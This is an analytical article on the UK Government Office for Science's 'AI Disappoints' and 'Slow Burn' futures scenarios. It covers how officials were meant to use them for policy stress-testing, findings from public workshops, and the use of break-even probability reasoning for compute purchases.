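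Governments have cooperated less on things that give them an advantage. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Withholding such resources belongs at the low end of GO-Science's cooperation scale. GO-Science now expects global competition to continue, and even its "Slow Burn" scenario includes strategic rivalry and trade controls.

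The scenario's score of 3 therefore looks optimistic for 2026, though a serious incident could still bring governments together before 2030. Slower progress might help them cooperate by lowering the stakes. But GO-Science also saw that it could hinder cooperation, because governments may stop giving AI priority if it no longer seems urgent.

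## What the scenario was for, and what replaced it in 2026

That loss of priority was one of the problems the Government Office for Science wanted officials to prepare for. A government that expects powerful AI buys computers, trains staff and may count on faster growth to pay for public services. If AI underdelivers, the government still has to cover those costs without the faster growth, and it may have neglected other ways to achieve that growth.

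In the full report, GO-Science noted that policymakers already hoped frontier AI would end the long stagnation in productivity that was hurting living standards and the public finances. Expectations have risen since. In its 2026 report, GO-Science expected AI to become the main source of continued productivity growth in the UK.

A slow scenario is also useful for checking precautions. Expensive preparations for systems that can escape human control would look excessive in 2030 if no such systems existed, while better protection against AI-enabled fraud would help in any of the five scenarios.

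### Productivity, labels and safety

In the UK government's 2023 paper, GO-Science ended the scenario with three questions for policymakers. In the full report, it turned them into advice.

GO-Science first asked how the UK would end its productivity stagnation if AI were not a big part of the solution. In the full report, it advises removing barriers to adopting AI, especially the shortage of skills. It singles out data and software engineering, because organisations need people who can connect AI tools to their existing IT systems. This is good advice if AI works but firms struggle to use it. It does not really answer the original question, because if the AI itself is poor, wider adoption will bring little and the gains will have to come from elsewhere. In the scenario, businesses and governments eventually invest more in people's skills and in other technologies.

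GO-Science also warned that products could be harder to regulate if companies stop calling them AI, but it did not propose a solution. One approach is to write rules about what a product does. A bank that unfairly refuses someone a loan has harmed that person whatever it calls its software. A regulator may still need the power to inspect the software to find out why the bank refused.

The remaining question was whether work on existing safety problems would slow once attention moved elsewhere. GO-Science advised policymakers not to neglect problems such as disinformation just because AI was no longer in the news.

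It also asked them to think beyond 2030, since several disappointing years could come before much larger advances. If investors left quickly, the government should consider whether to maintain British AI skills and infrastructure through the slump. The case seems stronger for skills than for hardware, because specialists who move abroad or change careers may not come back, while computer chips lose much of their value within a few years anyway.

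### How officials were meant to use it

GO-Science recommended three exercises, and officials can use "AI Disappoints" in each.

In backcasting, officials describe a 2030 they would like and work backwards to the present, noting what has to happen along the way. They then separate the steps they control from those they can only influence. British officials could not do much about weak frontier models, for example, but they could aim for a 2030 in which more firms had the skills to use them. Officials can also use backcasting to list warning signs of a future they want to avoid.

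To stress-test a policy, officials answer the same four questions for each of the five scenarios. They then compare all the answers to identify urgent actions and developments they need to track.

The third exercise deals with shocks. A policy everyone expects to work may fail, a trend may stop, or something unexpected may happen. GO-Science's example is big technology firms falling behind the frontier and failing to catch up. Officials ask whether the shock would make each scenario more or less likely, and whether the government could respond.

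### One policy in two futures

In January 2025, the UK government accepted a recommendation in its AI Opportunities Action Plan to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers, at least twentyfold by 2030. As an illustration, the table applies the stress-test grid to this commitment under "AI Disappoints" and under "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", in which a big lab launches what looks like AGI. The questions are slightly shortened from GO-Science's, and the answers did not come from GO-Science.

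| Question | AI Disappoints | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the policy easier or harder to deliver? | Chips probably get cheaper after the bust. Ministers find it harder to defend the spending, and skilled staff are scarce. | Political support is strong. The government has to compete with the big labs for chips, electricity and staff. |
| Is it a success or a failure in 2030? | It looks like a failure if ministers promised rapid growth. It looks better if scientists use the machines for other work, such as climate models. | It fails if the aim was to match the big labs, which have far more compute. It succeeds if independent researchers can use it to study advanced AI. |
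| Who benefits, and who does not? | University researchers and start-ups that have lost their investors benefit. Most firms do not, because their problems are poor data and a lack of skills. | Scientists and safety researchers benefit. Other electricity users may face higher prices. |
| What should the government start, stop, change or continue now? | Buy in stages, choose machines that suit many kinds of science, and train people to use them. | Secure chips and electricity early, protect the machines against theft of models, and reserve time for safety research. |

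In "Knife's Edge", the government should buy early, before chips and electricity become scarcer, but in "AI Disappoints" buying everything early is the main mistake. A contract that lets the government buy in stages, and speed up if AI keeps improving, would do reasonably well in both scenarios. An official who tested the policy only against futures with powerful AI would have seen little reason to pay for that flexibility.

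### What the public thought

GO-Science also commissioned the research company Thinks to find out how members of the public felt about the scenarios. Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, and each attended one workshop in person and one online. They first discussed the relative importance of safety, capability, use and constraints on AI. They agreed that safety mattered most and were more comfortable giving up capability than safety, though they did not want AI to be useless.

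The participants preferred "AI Disappoints" to the other four scenarios. One called the others gloomier and said that in this one "society is still here, and jobs are still here". They saw the main risk as wasting resources on developing and buying AI, and some would accept that waste to avoid the dangers of the other scenarios. Others would have relaxed the constraints a little to get more from the technology. The participants disagreed about whether the scenario was plausible. Some remembered earlier technologies that had not lived up to the hype, while others expected society's appetite for "the next big thing" to drive AI forward.

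A future that disappoints investors can therefore suit people who worry more about their jobs. But workshops with 32 people can show only the reasons people give, not how common each view is in Britain. GO-Science acknowledged that the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked, and that participants had less preparation than in a full public dialogue. Participants also chose among five deliberately difficult futures, so their preference for "AI Disappoints" does not mean they would prefer it to a future in which AI was safe and useful.

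Some participants thought "AI Disappoints" ideal because it combined high safety with high constraints. The facilitators' definition of "constraints" included stricter regulation and stronger laws, but the scenario contains no new UK regulation, so these participants may have liked something that was not in it.

### Little record of actual use

GO-Science wrote in 2026 that departments across government had used the original scenarios to stress-test policies and that the scenarios were regularly in demand. It did not list the policies or describe any decision that changed as a result. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) explains how departments are meant to use the new scenarios but gives no example of a department doing so.

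The only case study in the 2026 report is from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted three of the new scenarios and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others. All three assume advanced AI. The department treated high capability as a baseline because it wanted to know how the health and care system would deploy and govern such AI.

That choice was reasonable for the question, but it left out the futures in which AI brings less than the department hopes. A health service that plans around time savings from AI also needs to know how it would cope if those savings came late. The case study is evidence that a department found the method useful, but there is no published evidence that "AI Disappoints" or "Slow Burn" has changed a policy.

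### From "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn"

When GO-Science replaced the scenario, it changed the content as well as the name. It explained that AI was "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", even if the highest capabilities took longer to arrive, because developers could still find new ways to build existing systems into products. The numbers in the table are scores from 1 to 5.

| | AI Disappoints | Slow Burn |
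|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1. AI makes factual errors, struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close oversight. | 1. AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. It is weaker at open-ended work and sometimes needs human help. |
| Slowdown | Accuracy problems and a shortage of good data slow progress during the 2020s. | Progress slows only after 2028. The causes are limited compute, the limits of current designs and a lack of data on specialised work. |
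| Investment | A bust in 2025 causes a brief financial crisis. Investors move to fusion and quantum computing. | A correction in 2028 slows growth but does not cause a UK recession. The market has mostly recovered by 2030. |
| Access | 1. Big labs lead, but open-source developers get room to catch up. | 3. Open models narrow the gap, and developers compete on price. |
| Safety | 4. Slow progress gives researchers time for breakthroughs. | 4. Funding cuts limit research, but defences generally keep pace with attacks. |
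| Use | 2. Businesses make limited use of AI, and most people are indifferent. | 1. Many people use AI, but organisations limit its access and autonomy. Public opposition is considerable. |
| Jobs | No separate score. Most jobs stay the same. | 1. Junior and routine roles suffer most. Many office workers manage several AI agents. |
| Global cooperation | 3. Countries become more willing to work together. | 3. Rivalry and trade controls continue, but strong cyber defences prevent serious escalation. |

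"AI Disappoints" and "Slow Burn" both score 1 for capability but describe very different technology. GO-Science bases its scale on what seems plausible for 2030, and that range has moved up. A score of 1 now means systems "substantially more capable" than those of June 2026. The score for use fell from 2 to 1, even though far more people use AI in "Slow Burn", because 1 now means the lowest level of use GO-Science considers plausible. Scores from the two sets are therefore comparable only when read with their descriptions.

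The access score is also inconsistent. An annex comparing the two sets says GO-Science raised it from 1 to 2, but the scenario itself gives 3. A 3 fits the text better, since "Slow Burn" has affordable AI and open models that are catching up.

The most useful change is that weak economic results no longer depend on weak AI. In "Slow Burn", AI is very good at some work but unreliable at other work, and legal liability, public opposition and slow-moving organisations also limit its effect. GO-Science compares the pace of deployment to electrification in the early 20th century, and only a small proportion of firms have successfully integrated AI by 2030. This is much closer than "AI Disappoints" to the shallow use of AI in British firms today. It also gives officials more to work on, because a government can clarify who is liable for an AI system's mistakes more easily than it can improve a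 frontier model.

"Slow Burn" also looks ahead to 2040. If the barriers to adoption last, AI's economic legacy could be as modest as that of information technology in the 1990s. Or developers could find a new design that restarts rapid progress and surprises institutions used to a slow pace. GO-Science's earlier advice to consider keeping skills and infrastructure through a slump makes sense for that case too.

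None of the 2026 scenarios shows what would happen if AI stayed near its 2026 level. Other organisations do include slower scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a 2026 paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. "Progress Slows" resembles "Slow Burn", but in "Progress Stalls" the AI of 2030 is only about as capable as that of late 2025. The OECD team found too little evidence to rule out any of the four. "Plateau", in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, is closer to "AI Disappoints". In it, good data runs out, agents struggle with complex tasks and funding dries up. It has two possible endings. In one, a last huge training run brings only modest gains and AI shares crash, but cheap and useful tools spread anyway. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival openly releases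 a similar model, and hackers use versions without safeguards for a wave of cyberattacks. The think tank still considers a future without disruption unlikely, because existing AI can already change work and culture.

### Are scenarios without probabilities useful?

The scenarios have no probabilities, so an official can learn that a policy fails in "AI Disappoints" but not how much to spend on preventing that. A department that tests policies only against the scenarios with advanced AI has still, in effect, decided that the others are too unlikely to matter, without having to defend a probability estimate.

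GO-Science answers that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. This argument has merit. Each scenario is also so detailed that all its events are very unlikely to happen together, so a probability for the whole story would be of little use. Officials also do not need one to find policies that work in every future.

They do need some idea of likelihood when a policy helps in one future and wastes money in another. A break-even calculation can help. Suppose the government can pay *C* for the right to cancel part of a computing contract, and would save *L* by cancelling if AI stalled. If it cares only about the average cost, paying is worthwhile when the probability of a stall, *p*, satisfies:

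*p* > *C*/*L*

With illustrative figures of £20 million for *C* and £200 million for *L*, the threshold is 10%. Officials then only have to judge whether a stall is more or less likely than 10%, which is easier than giving an exact probability. GO-Science could recommend this extra step without assigning a probability to any scenario.

### A low end that dated quickly

"AI Disappoints" was meant to be useful until 2030, but GO-Science replaced it less than three years after writing it and less than 14 months after publishing the long version. GO-Science had warned that parts of the scenarios might soon become outdated. The criticism is still serious, because a plan that passes a test against weak AI can still fail if AI writes excellent code but few firms use it well.

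But a scenario can be useful without coming true. The advice on skills and old IT systems still applies. Revising a set of scenarios after three years of rapid change is also good practice, and GO-Science tried to make the new set last longer by describing outcomes in 2030 instead of following individual models.

The low end of the 2026 report already looks too low for software. On its slow path, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly complete tasks that would take about a working week, though with a success rate of only about 50%.

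Officials could avoid much of this problem by testing policies against a lower bound as well as the published scenarios. They could ask how a policy would fare if AI stopped improving on the day of the exercise. They would need to update the answer each time, but they would not have to guess in advance how weak the AI of 2030 might be.
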